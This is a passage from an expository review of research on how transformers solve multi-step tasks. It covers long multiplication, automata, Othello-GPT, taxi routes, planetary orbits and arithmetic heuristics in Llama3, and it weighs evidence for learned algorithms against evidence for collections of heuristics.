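Their explanation is *linearized subgraph matching*. A worked solution is a computation graph written out as a line of text, and many solutions share parts of their graphs. For example, the solutions to 7 × 49 and 7 × 149 both begin with 7 × 9 = 63, then carry the 6 to get 7 × 4 + 6 = 34. A model that has stored such fragments can reuse them in a new problem without having learned a general rule for multiplication.

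To test this, the researchers counted how often each value in the model's solutions appeared in the training data, reached by the same full calculation. Calculations from solutions with correct final answers appeared there significantly more often than calculations from solutions with wrong ones.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems. The training solutions contain only correct steps, so if a model writes 7 × 9 = 62, no later value that depends on the 62 can have a match in them. Wrong answers would therefore tend to have fewer matches even if the model were following the column method and making occasional mistakes. Practice could also produce the correlation, since a pupil who knows the method makes fewer mistakes with products that come up often.

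The fine-tuned GPT-3 made at least one mistake in 82.3% of the solutions where it got a four-digit by two-digit product right. Its training on worked solutions had not included products of this size. In these cases the answer can't simply have followed from the written steps, which is hard to reconcile with the column method. Dziri and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had memorized many products from its original training data, which they could not inspect.

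### How errors compound

They also give a theoretical reason to expect failure on large problems. If a model gets each step wrong with probability $e$, and the errors are independent, the chance that all $n$ steps are right is

$$(1 - e)^n$$

If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance of getting every step right is about 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500. The conclusion that models will usually fail on long tasks also assumes that the error rate does not improve and that a wrong intermediate value rarely leads to the right answer.

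Independence matters a great deal. Suppose that a model misreads one problem in ten and makes no mistakes in the other nine. Its accuracy is then 90% however long the problems are. The possibility of recovery matters too. For steps that follow one another in a chain, Dziri and colleagues allow the model to get from a wrong value back to a right one with probability at most $c$, and their bound on accuracy then levels off at

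$$\frac{c}{c + e}$$

If $e$ is 1% and $c$ is 0.1%, accuracy on long problems can't stay above about 9%. If $c$ is 9% instead, the limit is 90%. The researchers expect $c$ to be tiny because they are considering recovery by luck, but a model that checks its work could have a much higher $c$.

The formula also applies to a person doing long multiplication by hand. It predicts that imperfect solvers fail on long problems, whether or not they use shortcuts.

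### Functional equivalence and coverage

"Pattern matching" is a vague term, and almost any success or failure can be put down to it afterwards. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, give a definition that makes predictions in advance. Imagine a learner that has seen these results of an unknown three-symbol rule:

| First two symbols | Followed by P | Followed by Q | Followed by R |
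|---|---|---|---|
| A B | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| C D | 4 | 7 | ? |
| E F | 9 | ? | ? |

A B and C D gave the same result in the two contexts where the learner has seen both. These two supporting contexts make them *functionally equivalent*. If the learner treats them as interchangeable, it will predict 2 for C D R. E F behaves differently from both, so the table provides no basis for predicting E F Q.

The *coverage* of a training set consists of its inputs and every input that a chain of such swaps can reach from them. C D R is covered, but E F Q is not. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalization within coverage. Coverage depends only on the data, so they can calculate it before training a model.

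Researchers trained small transformers on a task with two hidden steps. One function turned the first two symbols into an intermediate value, and a second combined this value with the third symbol. Both functions were random tables over 50 symbols, so there was no arithmetic or other regularity to exploit. With 5,000 training examples, every test problem built from familiar steps had at least one supporting context, but one was often not enough. In a model trained on 10,000 examples, accuracy rose sooner and higher on problems with more supporting contexts.

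Accuracy outside coverage stayed at about 2%, which is chance. This result isn't specific to transformers, because no learner could work out an entry in a random table that never appeared in training. The researchers use these problems only as a control.

To reach 99% accuracy on covered problems, the training set had to grow roughly as the number of symbols to the power 2.26, so doubling the symbols required nearly five times as many examples. This agrees with the researchers' proof that the exponent lies between 2 and 2.5. The exponent did not change noticeably between models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. A task with three hidden steps had an exponent of 2.58, but only 1.76 when the models learned to write out the intermediate values. Chain of thought therefore let the models learn from much less training data, because each written step is a small problem of its own.

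It did not remove a difficulty that Chang and colleagues call *path ambiguity*. Suppose the price of a cinema ticket depends on the film and the day, and the total bill depends on the price, the seat and, again, the day. A Monday film and a Saturday film may have the same ticket price, but swapping one for the other can still change the bill. Because the day affects the bill both directly and through the price, the learner rarely sees evidence that equal prices are interchangeable.

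With this structure, models failed on many new combinations even after training on 50,000 of about 61,000 possible combinations. Extremely long training raised accuracy to 96%, but the model had formed a separate representation of each intermediate value for every value of the shared symbol. Writing out the intermediate value improved accuracy, but it was still lower than on the simpler task with the same training.

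A model that matches patterns in this sense can still compute intermediate results. In the two-step task without path ambiguity, the models gave similar internal vectors to pairs of symbols with the same intermediate value, and causal tests confirmed that the later computation used these vectors. Real tasks also have regularities that Chang and colleagues deliberately left out. Long multiplication, for instance, uses the same table of digit products in every column, so a learner could apply what it learned in one column to the others.

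### Word problems from a generator

A more favourable result comes from computer-generated word problems. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, built a collection called iGSM, in which each problem describes how several quantities depend on one another. A small example might state that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and ask for Y. The shortest solution calculates X and then Y, and leaves out E. The actual problems have up to 32 operations and use arithmetic modulo 23 to keep the calculations easy.

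The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on problems with at most 21 operations. Problems with 21 operations have at least 90 trillion solution templates, far more than the model could store in its roughly 100 million parameters. No template in the test set occurred in training. The model solved 99% of new problems like those in its training data. It also solved most longer problems, although its accuracy fell to about 80% at the hardest levels.

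The model's solutions almost never included an unnecessary quantity, which suggests that it worked out what it needed before it began to write. Ye and colleagues tested this by probing the model just after it had read the question and before it wrote anything. For a model trained on up to 15 operations, the probes identified which quantities the answer required with 95–99.8% accuracy. The same kind of probe did much worse on an untrained network, so the information probably came from the model rather than from the probe's own training. When the model calculated an unnecessary quantity, the probe had marked that quantity as necessary in half to five sixths of cases. This links the internal plan to what the model writes, though only an intervention could show that one causes the other.

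Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained similar models on up to 15 operations and checked every written step by program. Their main model had learned only from valid solutions, and a second one had learned to give the answer alone:

| Operations | Right answers, with written solution | Right answers, answer only | Share of first column's right answers with an invalid solution |
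|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 24.7% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 18.0% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 17.7% | 31.6% |

Always answering 0 would score about 15%, so without written steps the model could do little more than guess on long problems. Writing out solutions clearly helped, but at 23 operations nearly a third of the right answers came with a solution that doesn't support them. About half of these solutions used the wrong quantity in a step, which doesn't change the answer if, say, both quantities happen to equal 21. Such coincidences explain some of these right answers but probably not all. Of the 2,470 problems at 23 operations for which the model didn't produce both a valid solution and the right answer, it still answered 750 (30%) correctly.

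Puduppully and colleagues also question the evidence for planning. Every training problem asks for the quantity at the end of the chain of dependencies, so a model that always calculates towards the end would seem to be choosing what the question needs. They kept the problems but asked about a different quantity. At 20 operations, the share of correctly answered problems with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant statements. Most of the extra steps led towards the old end of the chain, as expected if the model had learned a habit in training.

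They fairly conclude that short solutions alone do not establish planning, but attributing the absence of extra steps to how the questions are posed seems to go too far. A model that could only calculate towards the end would have included extra steps in most of its solutions to the changed questions, whereas over 90% had none. The model does have this habit, but it usually adjusted its solution to the question.

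### Lining up the digits

Models trained on short problems can also sometimes solve longer ones. Column addition requires adding units to units and tens to tens, but a transformer that reads two long numbers as a string of digits may lose track of which digits belong together. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave each digit an extra label for its place within its number and wrote the numbers backwards, so that the units digit always came first and matching digits had the same label.

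With the new labels, models trained on numbers of up to 20 digits added 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. If errors on the 100 digits are independent, that is about one error in 10,000 digits, so compounding errors do not rule out high accuracy on long problems. The new labels worked on numbers six times as long as those in training, compared with about two and a half times for the best earlier methods.

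During training, the labels started from a random number between 1 and 100, so a 20-digit number could have labels as high as 119. The new models therefore learned labels that they would need only for longer numbers, but the method stops working at about 120 digits unless the range is widened. The researchers had also solved part of the problem themselves by lining up the digits, which is the first step of column addition. The models learned the rest of the procedure well enough to add numbers far longer than any they had seen, which they could not have done by storing sums.

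### Why multiplication is harder to learn

Multiplication requires a model to combine digits from all over the two numbers. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied products of two four-digit numbers. Counting columns from 0 at the right, the running value in column $k$ is

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are digits of the two numbers and $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the column before. The last digit of $\hat{c}_k$ goes into the answer and the rest is the next carry. In the tens column of 7 × 49, for example, $\hat{c}_1$ is 28 + 6 = 34. The units digit of a product depends on one pair of digits, while the thousands digit depends on ten pairs, four in its own column and six that affect the carry.

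The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 multiplication problems and their answers. It got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole products. It learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost digit first, much as relative information gain would predict, and never learned four of the digits in between. A 12-layer model did no better.

Another two-layer model reached 100% accuracy after a different kind of training, called *implicit chain of thought*. At first, its training examples contained every partial product and running total. The researchers then removed a few of these steps at each stage, until only the question and the answer remained. The final model multiplied without writing any intermediate steps. It could not have memorized the products, since there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers.

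In the model's first layer, attention heads picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products at earlier positions in the text. In the second layer, other heads collected the products needed for each digit of the answer. A probe recovered $\hat{c}_k$ much more accurately from this model than from the one that had failed.

Bai and colleagues then returned to ordinary training but added a penalty for failing to represent $\hat{c}_k$ internally. Accuracy rose to 99%. A two-layer transformer can therefore implement a procedure that works on four-digit numbers, but training on answers alone stalls before the network learns it. This undermines the suggestion in *Faith and Fate* that producing text one token at a time is the basic obstacle. All the tests used four-digit numbers, so they don't show that the network learned an algorithm for numbers of any length.

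Both successful methods give the model intermediate values that it would otherwise have to discover. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from the usual way of writing numbers in a line. If the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring values, and the paper claims that a network with 321 parameters is then sufficient. As with McLeish and colleagues' labels, the person who chooses the grid solves part of the problem for the network.

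Larger models may also do better. Bai and colleagues found no benefit from increasing the number of layers from 2 to 12, but they cite a 2023 study in which a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters reached 95% accuracy. The large general-purpose models they cite as failing are GPT-4 and Llama 3.2 90B, which newer models have replaced. Bai and colleagues also note that some commercial models that multiply correctly may be using tools. A correct product from a current chatbot is therefore evidence of the network's own ability only if code execution was off. Even then, a reasoning model can write out the partial products, which the models in this experiment could not do at test time.

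### From small models to large ones

Training a model from scratch guarantees that the test problems are new to it and lets researchers change one feature of the training data at a time, as Puduppully and colleagues did when they removed the written solutions. Fine-tuning GPT-3 offers less control because its earlier training may have included an unknown number of arithmetic problems.

However, the results may not apply to large pretrained models. A network trained only on questions and products has to work out carrying from them, whereas a large model has also been trained on explanations of long multiplication and many worked examples. The large model may also have learned skills elsewhere, such as copying a value or following a list of steps, that make a general procedure easier to learn. Chang and colleagues' exponents held over a twentyfold range of model sizes, but they are for random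 tables, in which there was nothing to learn except the entries.

Ye and colleagues decline to apply their findings directly to models like GPT-4. They did observe GPT-4 and GPT-4o calculating unnecessary quantities, as their small model did, but the models could make this mistake for different reasons. To find out how a pretrained model does arithmetic, researchers have to examine its neurons and attention heads.

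## Training on state machines, games and orbits

Long multiplication mixes several skills, such as recalling digit products, carrying, and lining up columns. A simpler way to study how a network handles many steps is to train it to imitate a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input symbol:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

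Here $q_t$ is the state after $t$ symbols, $\sigma_t$ is the latest symbol, and $\delta$ is the rule. For example, the *parity* automaton tracks whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. It starts in the state "even". A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it alone. On the input 1011 it goes through these steps:

1. Read 1 and switch to odd.
2. Read 0 and stay at odd.
3. Read 1 and switch to even.
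4. Read 1 and switch to odd.

Counting the ones gives the same answer, since there are three and 3 modulo 2 is 1, which means odd. This method gives the right result for every string of bits without computing the intermediate states.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) calls a solution a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the number of input symbols. Counting the ones is such a shortcut, but it isn't a heuristic, because it is never wrong. A clearer name is *shallow exact solution*, meaning a parallel computation that replaces many sequential steps and is still correct up to a given input length. Skipping the obvious steps is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a network relies on heuristics.

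### Many steps in a few layers

Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can imitate any finite automaton without using a separate layer for each step. Taking one step per layer would require about 100 layers for 100 symbols, and their construction needs far fewer. It combines the effects of the symbols before it works out any state. In the parity automaton, a 1 means "switch" and a 0 means "keep", so 1011 becomes switch, keep, switch, switch. The first pair combines to "switch" and the second to "keep". Those two combine to "switch", which turns the starting state "even" into "odd".

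Each round of pairing halves the number of pieces. Four symbols take 2 rounds, 100 take 7, and a million take 20, so the depth grows with the logarithm of the length. The method works for every automaton because successive changes can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same. The MLP layers need a width that grows with the square of the number of states.

Some automata need even less depth. A single layer can compute parity: an attention head that gives every position equal weight finds the proportion of ones, which yields the count, and the MLP then converts the count to odd or even. This may look like a special trick for an easy problem, but Liu and colleagues show that a large class of automata allows a depth that doesn't grow with the input at all. They use the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which breaks automata into simple parts, much as whole numbers break into primes.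 For the automata in this class, which mathematicians call *solvable*, there are two kinds of part:

- **Counters** that start again from 0 after reaching a fixed number, as in parity.
- **Memory units** that hold a value until a symbol overwrites it. A lamp with an "on" button and an "off" button is one. Only the last press matters, and an attention head can find it.

Each part needs one layer, and later parts can use the output of earlier ones. Take the example of tracking three cups in a row. Any reshuffling of the cups is a rotation by 0, 1 or 2 places, possibly combined with a swap of two cups. One counter records whether the number of swaps so far is even or odd. A second counter adds up the rotations modulo 3, but subtracts any rotation that comes after an odd number of swaps, because a swap reverses the direction of later rotations. The second counter depends on the first, but both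 are sums that a network can compute for all positions in the sequence at once.

The theorem guarantees that such a solution exists but does not show how to find it. The widths in Liu and colleagues' general bound also grow at least exponentially with the number of states, so the result is more useful for showing what is possible than for designing a model.

With five cups, the trick stops working, because some reshufflings don't break down into counters. If a transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width could track five cups over sequences of any length, the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same. Most researchers believe they differ, but nobody has proved it. The pairing method still works for five cups, because its depth can grow with the length of the sequence.

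### What training finds

These proofs concern what a transformer could do if someone set its weights by hand. To see what training produces, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, with sequences of 100 symbols. The networks saw at most a million sequences, and there are about $10^{30}$ strings of 100 bits, so a network could not succeed by memorizing them. For every automaton, including the one that tracks five objects, at least one network exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. The harder automata needed more layers, as the theory predicts. These figures come from the best of 20 training runs, and training was unstable.

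High accuracy on sequences like those in training did not carry over to different ones. Each training bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, so more than 99% of the full sequences contained between 35 and 65 ones. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of ones, accuracy on parity fell, and the errors were concentrated on counts that were rare in training. A network that counts the ones and then looks up whether the count is odd would behave this way. This method is exact if the lookup table is complete, but a count such as 80 almost never appeared in training, so its entry may be missing or wrong. Liu and colleagues conclude that a half-learned shortcut in their sense can also be a shortcut in the usual, unreliable sense.

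Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Shifting the position labels at random during training helped, because it exposed the network to the larger labels, but it didn't solve the problem. Making the transformer write out the state after each symbol and biasing its attention towards recent text worked better, giving perfect accuracy on the altered and longer parity sequences. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a stored state, also had perfect accuracy on them. Both solutions are slower than the parallel method, since 100 symbols again take 100 steps.

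### Two ways to track reshuffled objects

Liu and colleagues looked at some attention patterns but didn't claim to know which solutions their networks had found. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) investigated which solutions models learn for tracking three or five objects through 100 reshufflings. Li, Guo and Andreas mostly fine-tuned Pythia, a family of small pretrained language models, to give the order of the objects after every reshuffling.

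The researchers used activation patching to trace the computation. They changed the first reshuffling in a sequence, then restored the original activations at the first few positions in one layer. If this brought back the original answer, the information needed for the answer had not yet moved from those positions to the last one. This information should move one position per layer if the model simulates one step per layer, while the distance should double at each layer if the model uses the pairing method.

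The distance roughly doubled in every model whose mechanism they could classify. They found no evidence of step-by-step simulation, and none of a solution with fixed depth, even for three objects, where one exists. But the models fell into two groups:

- **Associative** models combined the reshufflings in pairs, then pairs of pairs, much as in Liu and colleagues' construction.
- **Parity-associative** models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. Three objects have six possible orders, three of which need an even number of swaps, so this rules out half of the answers. The models then used a version of the pairing method to choose among the rest.

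In the second group of models, a probe could read the parity from early layers, and there were attention heads that picked out the odd permutations. Neither was true of the first group.

Li and colleagues call parity a heuristic because it is a partial feature that is easy to compute and narrows down the answer. Unlike most heuristics, it is never wrong, since the half of the possible orders it leaves always includes the correct one. As the sequences grew longer, the parity-associative models began to choose the wrong order while still getting its parity right. Their method for choosing among the remaining orders failed first, and Li and colleagues suspect that this method relies on memorization or on further heuristics. The associative models usually generalized better to longer sequences, although they too failed somewhere beyond the training length.

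The order of the training examples could be enough to determine which mechanism a model learned, much as it affected which copies of BERT learned not to rely on word overlap. The type of model and its pretraining also mattered. Pretrained Pythia models tended to become associative, while those trained from scratch tended to become parity-associative, and GPT-2 models split about evenly. Li and colleagues could also make a model parity-associative by training it on parity first, even if it was a pretrained Pythia model.

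These labels are approximate. The researchers point out that each mechanism would produce the patterns they looked for, but another mechanism might too.

### The board inside an Othello model

In both studies, researchers gave the network the correct state during training. Language models normally receive only text and have to infer what it describes. The board game Othello allows this problem to be studied under controlled conditions. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves such as "F5 D6 C5". They never gave it the board or the rules, but after it trained on random legal games, only about one in 10,000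 of its top predictions was illegal.

Probes could recover the whole board from Othello-GPT's internal vectors. The first successful probes were small neural networks that might have computed part of the board state themselves. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* reports that a much simpler, linear probe is enough, provided it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

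The network also uses this information. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, changed the internal vectors to encode a slightly different board. The network then almost always predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. This is good evidence that Othello-GPT computes an intermediate result and bases its answer on it.

Researchers who examined the model's neurons in 2024 concluded that it probably computes the board using many local rules. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the stored board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as that player's discs. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The neuron also responds regardless of who owned B4 and C4, so it sometimes responds when the move doesn't capture them, and later layers have to correct the result.

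Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 of these patterns, and individual neurons in three layers detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Some neurons respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, which is useful because corner moves are rarely legal early on. Switching off a pattern neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 percentage points on average, which is roughly what one would expect if many small contributions add up to the prediction.

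The depth of the network helps to explain this. To work out which discs a move captures, the network has to know who owned them, and that depends on all the earlier captures. A game can last 60 moves, but the network has only eight layers, so it can't replay the game one move at a time. Liu and colleagues' pairing method doesn't help either, because the width it needs grows with the number of states, and Othello has far too many possible boards for that. A network of this shape may not be able to do much better than a collection of rules that are usually right and compensate for one another's errors.

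The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also contains a more compact algorithm. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a speculative forum post that welcomes the result, acknowledges that the evidence is biased because simple rules are easier to find than complex structures, and that almost any computation can be described as a bag of heuristics if the bag can be any size. The post also suggests that a model of the world can itself consist of heuristics. This fits Othello-GPT well, since the network uses many local rules to fill in an internal board that later layers use.

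### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A high rate of legal moves doesn't establish that a model tracks the state of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the board chooses a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

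They therefore propose two tests that check more than the next symbol. Both follow from the classic theorem that, for any two different states of an automaton, some sequence of symbols is allowed from one and not from the other. That sequence may be long, so a test of only the next symbol can miss the difference.

- **Compression**: if two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
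- **Distinction**: if two sequences lead to different states, the model should allow continuations after one that it rules out after the other, and these should be the right ones.

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers that had learned to give directions in Manhattan. Each training example had a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "east, north". The start and end points came from records of real taxi rides, but the researchers generated most of the routes. One model learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes with simulated traffic delays, and a third from random walks through the streets. The researchers also tested two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal games.

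| Training data | Valid routes or games | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) | Valid with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 10% | 35% | 20% | 8% |
| Routes with traffic | 96% | 5% | 37% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 100% | 0% | 65% | 27% | 5% |
| Random Othello | 100% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

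*Precision* is the share of the model's distinguishing continuations that are correct, and *recall* is the share of all correct ones that the model finds. For the last column, the researchers gave each turn or move a 10% chance of being replaced by another legal one.

The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time, but it handled detours poorly. When each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. A typical route in its training data has almost 40 turns, so about a third of the routes would have included a detour. A single detour was therefore usually enough to make the model direct the taxi along a street that doesn't exist.

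The low distinction scores of the first two models are harder to interpret. The test counts any legal route as a correct continuation, however roundabout. A model that had learned shortest routes perfectly would give most roundabout routes almost no probability, so it could score badly even with an accurate map. This objection doesn't apply to the detours, where the models chose illegal turns.

The compression test is also strict. A model fails on a pair of sequences if it rejects even one of up to 30 sampled continuations. If its errors were independent, a model that handled 97.7% of continuations correctly would pass only about 50% of the time, which is the score of the model trained on random walks. Occasional random errors could therefore explain that score. To test this, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the street map implied by each model's routes. The random-walk model's map contained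 streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one. This suggests that the model's errors were not just random, although it had learned enough about the streets to handle frequent detours.

In Othello, the model trained on random games passed every test. The 2024 analysis of neurons also used a model trained on random games, so a network can apparently track a state almost perfectly with a large collection of local rules. The model trained on championship games failed, although it also played legal games when it chose every move itself. Strong players choose only a small fraction of the legal moves, so its training data contained much less information about which moves the rules allow. The two results differ because of the training data, which is a good reason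 not to treat "Othello-GPT" as a single finding.

The researchers also adapted the tests for large language models of the time, using puzzles about who sits in which seat. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique solution, but it passed the compression test only 21% of the time. When two sets of clues were worded differently but left the same seating plans open, it often gave different answers about whether a new statement was possible.

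### Orbits without gravity

These tests measure whether a model behaves consistently on the task it was trained for, but a person who understands how something works can also apply that understanding to new tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this ability called an *inductive bias probe*. The researchers fine-tune a trained model on a small amount of data for a new task and look at how it generalizes. A model that has learned the underlying states should treat two inputs alike when they lead to the same state.

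For Othello, the researchers assigned random labels of 0 or 1 to boards and fine-tuned a model on 100 examples at a time. Transformers that had learned to play Othello were no more consistent than untrained ones at giving the same label to games with the same board, and they were worse at distinguishing different boards. This seems to be partly because the models tended to group boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to reconstruct the board, it often produced one with some discs wrong but exactly the right legal moves.

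This is compatible with the evidence for an internal board. Editing shows that Othello-GPT uses its board to choose moves, whereas the probe shows which features a network relies on most readily when it learns something new from a few examples. A feature can matter for choosing moves but have little influence on this new learning.

The best-known experiment in the study concerns planets. Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses in the early 17th century, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force of gravity,

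$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five different samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a simple model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

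A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network may have been unable to learn it from positions. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the formula was still wrong.

The researchers conclude that the network behaves as if it had learned a separate heuristic for each task. The evidence that it did not use Newton's law is strong, but the evidence for five separate laws is weaker, because a search for a formula always returns one, even if the predictions follow no simple law. In that case, small differences between samples could easily change which formula fits best.

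The network's failure to find Newton's law also doesn't show that it predicted orbits by heuristics, because it could have learned another general rule. The simulated planets did not attract one another, so each followed a perfect ellipse. Kepler's laws therefore described all of the training data exactly, and a network could have used them to predict every orbit without representing any force.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the transformer had not learned the force. The first problem they found was that the original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. Neighbouring positions therefore began training with unrelated vectors, and the network never learned precisely which positions were close together. In its internal vectors, a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud. Without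 accurate positions, the network could hardly work out distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

They made three changes:

1. They gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions had similar inputs.
2. They added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that small errors in its predictions did not build up.
3. They restricted its attention to the last few positions.

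With only the first two changes, the network learned a version of Kepler's description and fitted an ellipse to all the earlier positions. With the third, it formed an internal representation of the gravitational force. This is because a planet's next position depends only on its current position and velocity, which two recent positions are enough to estimate. A network given the whole orbit can extend the curve, but one given only the last few points has to compute how the motion is changing.

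This shows that transformers can learn something like Newton's law from orbits, and that the original failure depended partly on how the researchers presented the data. But the third change gives the network an important part of the answer, because someone has to know that only the recent past matters, just as the researchers who labelled the digits for column addition had to know which ones belong together. The new experiments were also simpler, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass, so the network could not learn how gravity depends on mass.

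## Heuristic neurons behind arithmetic

A pretrained language model picks up arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, whereas the networks that tracked cups, game boards or planets were mostly trained for that one task. Researchers have to work out afterwards which method the language model learned. Nikankin and colleagues tried to do this for Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without training them further on arithmetic. Most of their detailed results are for Llama3-8B.

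Their running example is "226 − 68 =". Someone using the column method has to borrow twice:

1. 6 − 8 is negative, so borrow a ten. 16 − 8 = 8.
2. Only one ten is left, and 1 − 6 is negative, so borrow a hundred. 11 − 6 = 5.
3. One hundred is left, so the answer is 158.

Llama3-8B has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so in this experiment it had to produce "158" in one forward pass, without writing down a borrow.

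### From the prompt to the answer

To find the components that matter, the researchers patched in activity from unrelated prompts such as "21 + 17 =", one attention head or MLP layer at a time. Few attention heads had much effect, while most MLP layers did. The computation seems to run like this:

1. The first MLP layer adds information about each number to that number's vector. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100 and another to numbers that end in 8.
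2. Three attention heads copy the first number, the minus sign and the second number to the position of the "=".
3. The MLP layers in the second half of the network use all three to produce the answer.

A linear probe could recover the answer with high accuracy only at the "=", and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. The three heads also appear to only copy information. When the researchers stopped earlier heads from moving information into the positions that these heads read, the circuit worked just as well. So the two numbers probably do not interact until they reach the last position, where the MLP layers do the arithmetic.

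The researchers then measured each circuit's faithfulness, using only problems that the model gets right. They report an average of 0.96 over the four operations. Multiplication scored lowest, at 0.90, even though its circuit has 20 attention heads and the others have six each.

Faithfulness compares logits rather than counting right answers, so a score of 0.96 does not mean that the circuit alone gets 96% of the problems right. Suppose the circuit gives the correct answer, 158, a logit of 19.5 and a wrong answer a logit of 20, a ratio of 0.975. If the ratio is 1 for the full model and 0.4 with every component set to its average activity, the faithfulness is 0.575 / 0.6, or about 0.96, even though the circuit's answer is wrong. The score also depends on how the experimenter switches off the other components. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports systematically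 lower scores when those components take their activity from other prompts instead of an average. The later experiments, which measure whether the model still answers correctly, are therefore better evidence.

### Rules for ranges, remainders and digits

The researchers call the fixed vector that a neuron adds its value vector. Leaving normalization aside, the direct contribution of neuron $n$ in layer $l$ to the logit of an answer $r$ is

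$$a^{l}_n \,(v^{l}_n \cdot u_r)$$

where $a^{l}_n$ is the neuron's activation, $v^{l}_n$ is its value vector, and $u_r$ is the vector that the model uses to score the token $r$. The activation depends on the problem, but the value vector does not. A neuron can therefore only decide how strongly to push, and it always pushes for the same set of answers.

The researchers patched every neuron in the later layers separately and found that very few had a large effect. Keeping the top 200 in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness. They then recorded how strongly each of these neurons responds to every pair of numbers up to 300. One in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, which includes 226 − 68, and it raises the logits of answers in that range. Others fit different rules:

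| Type | The neuron responds when... | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number or the result lies in an interval | the result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | a number or the result leaves a certain remainder | the result is divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | a number or the result has certain digits in certain places | the result has a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical numbers | the two numbers are equal | in subtraction, it favours 0 |
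| Several results (division only) | the result is one of two to four unrelated numbers | the result is 4, 5 or 7 |

As in the example of 47 + 38, a few such rules together can single out the answer. Only 158 lies between 150 and 180, leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, is even, and has a 5 in the tens place. (The range rule is the one observed for this problem, and the other three are illustrations.)

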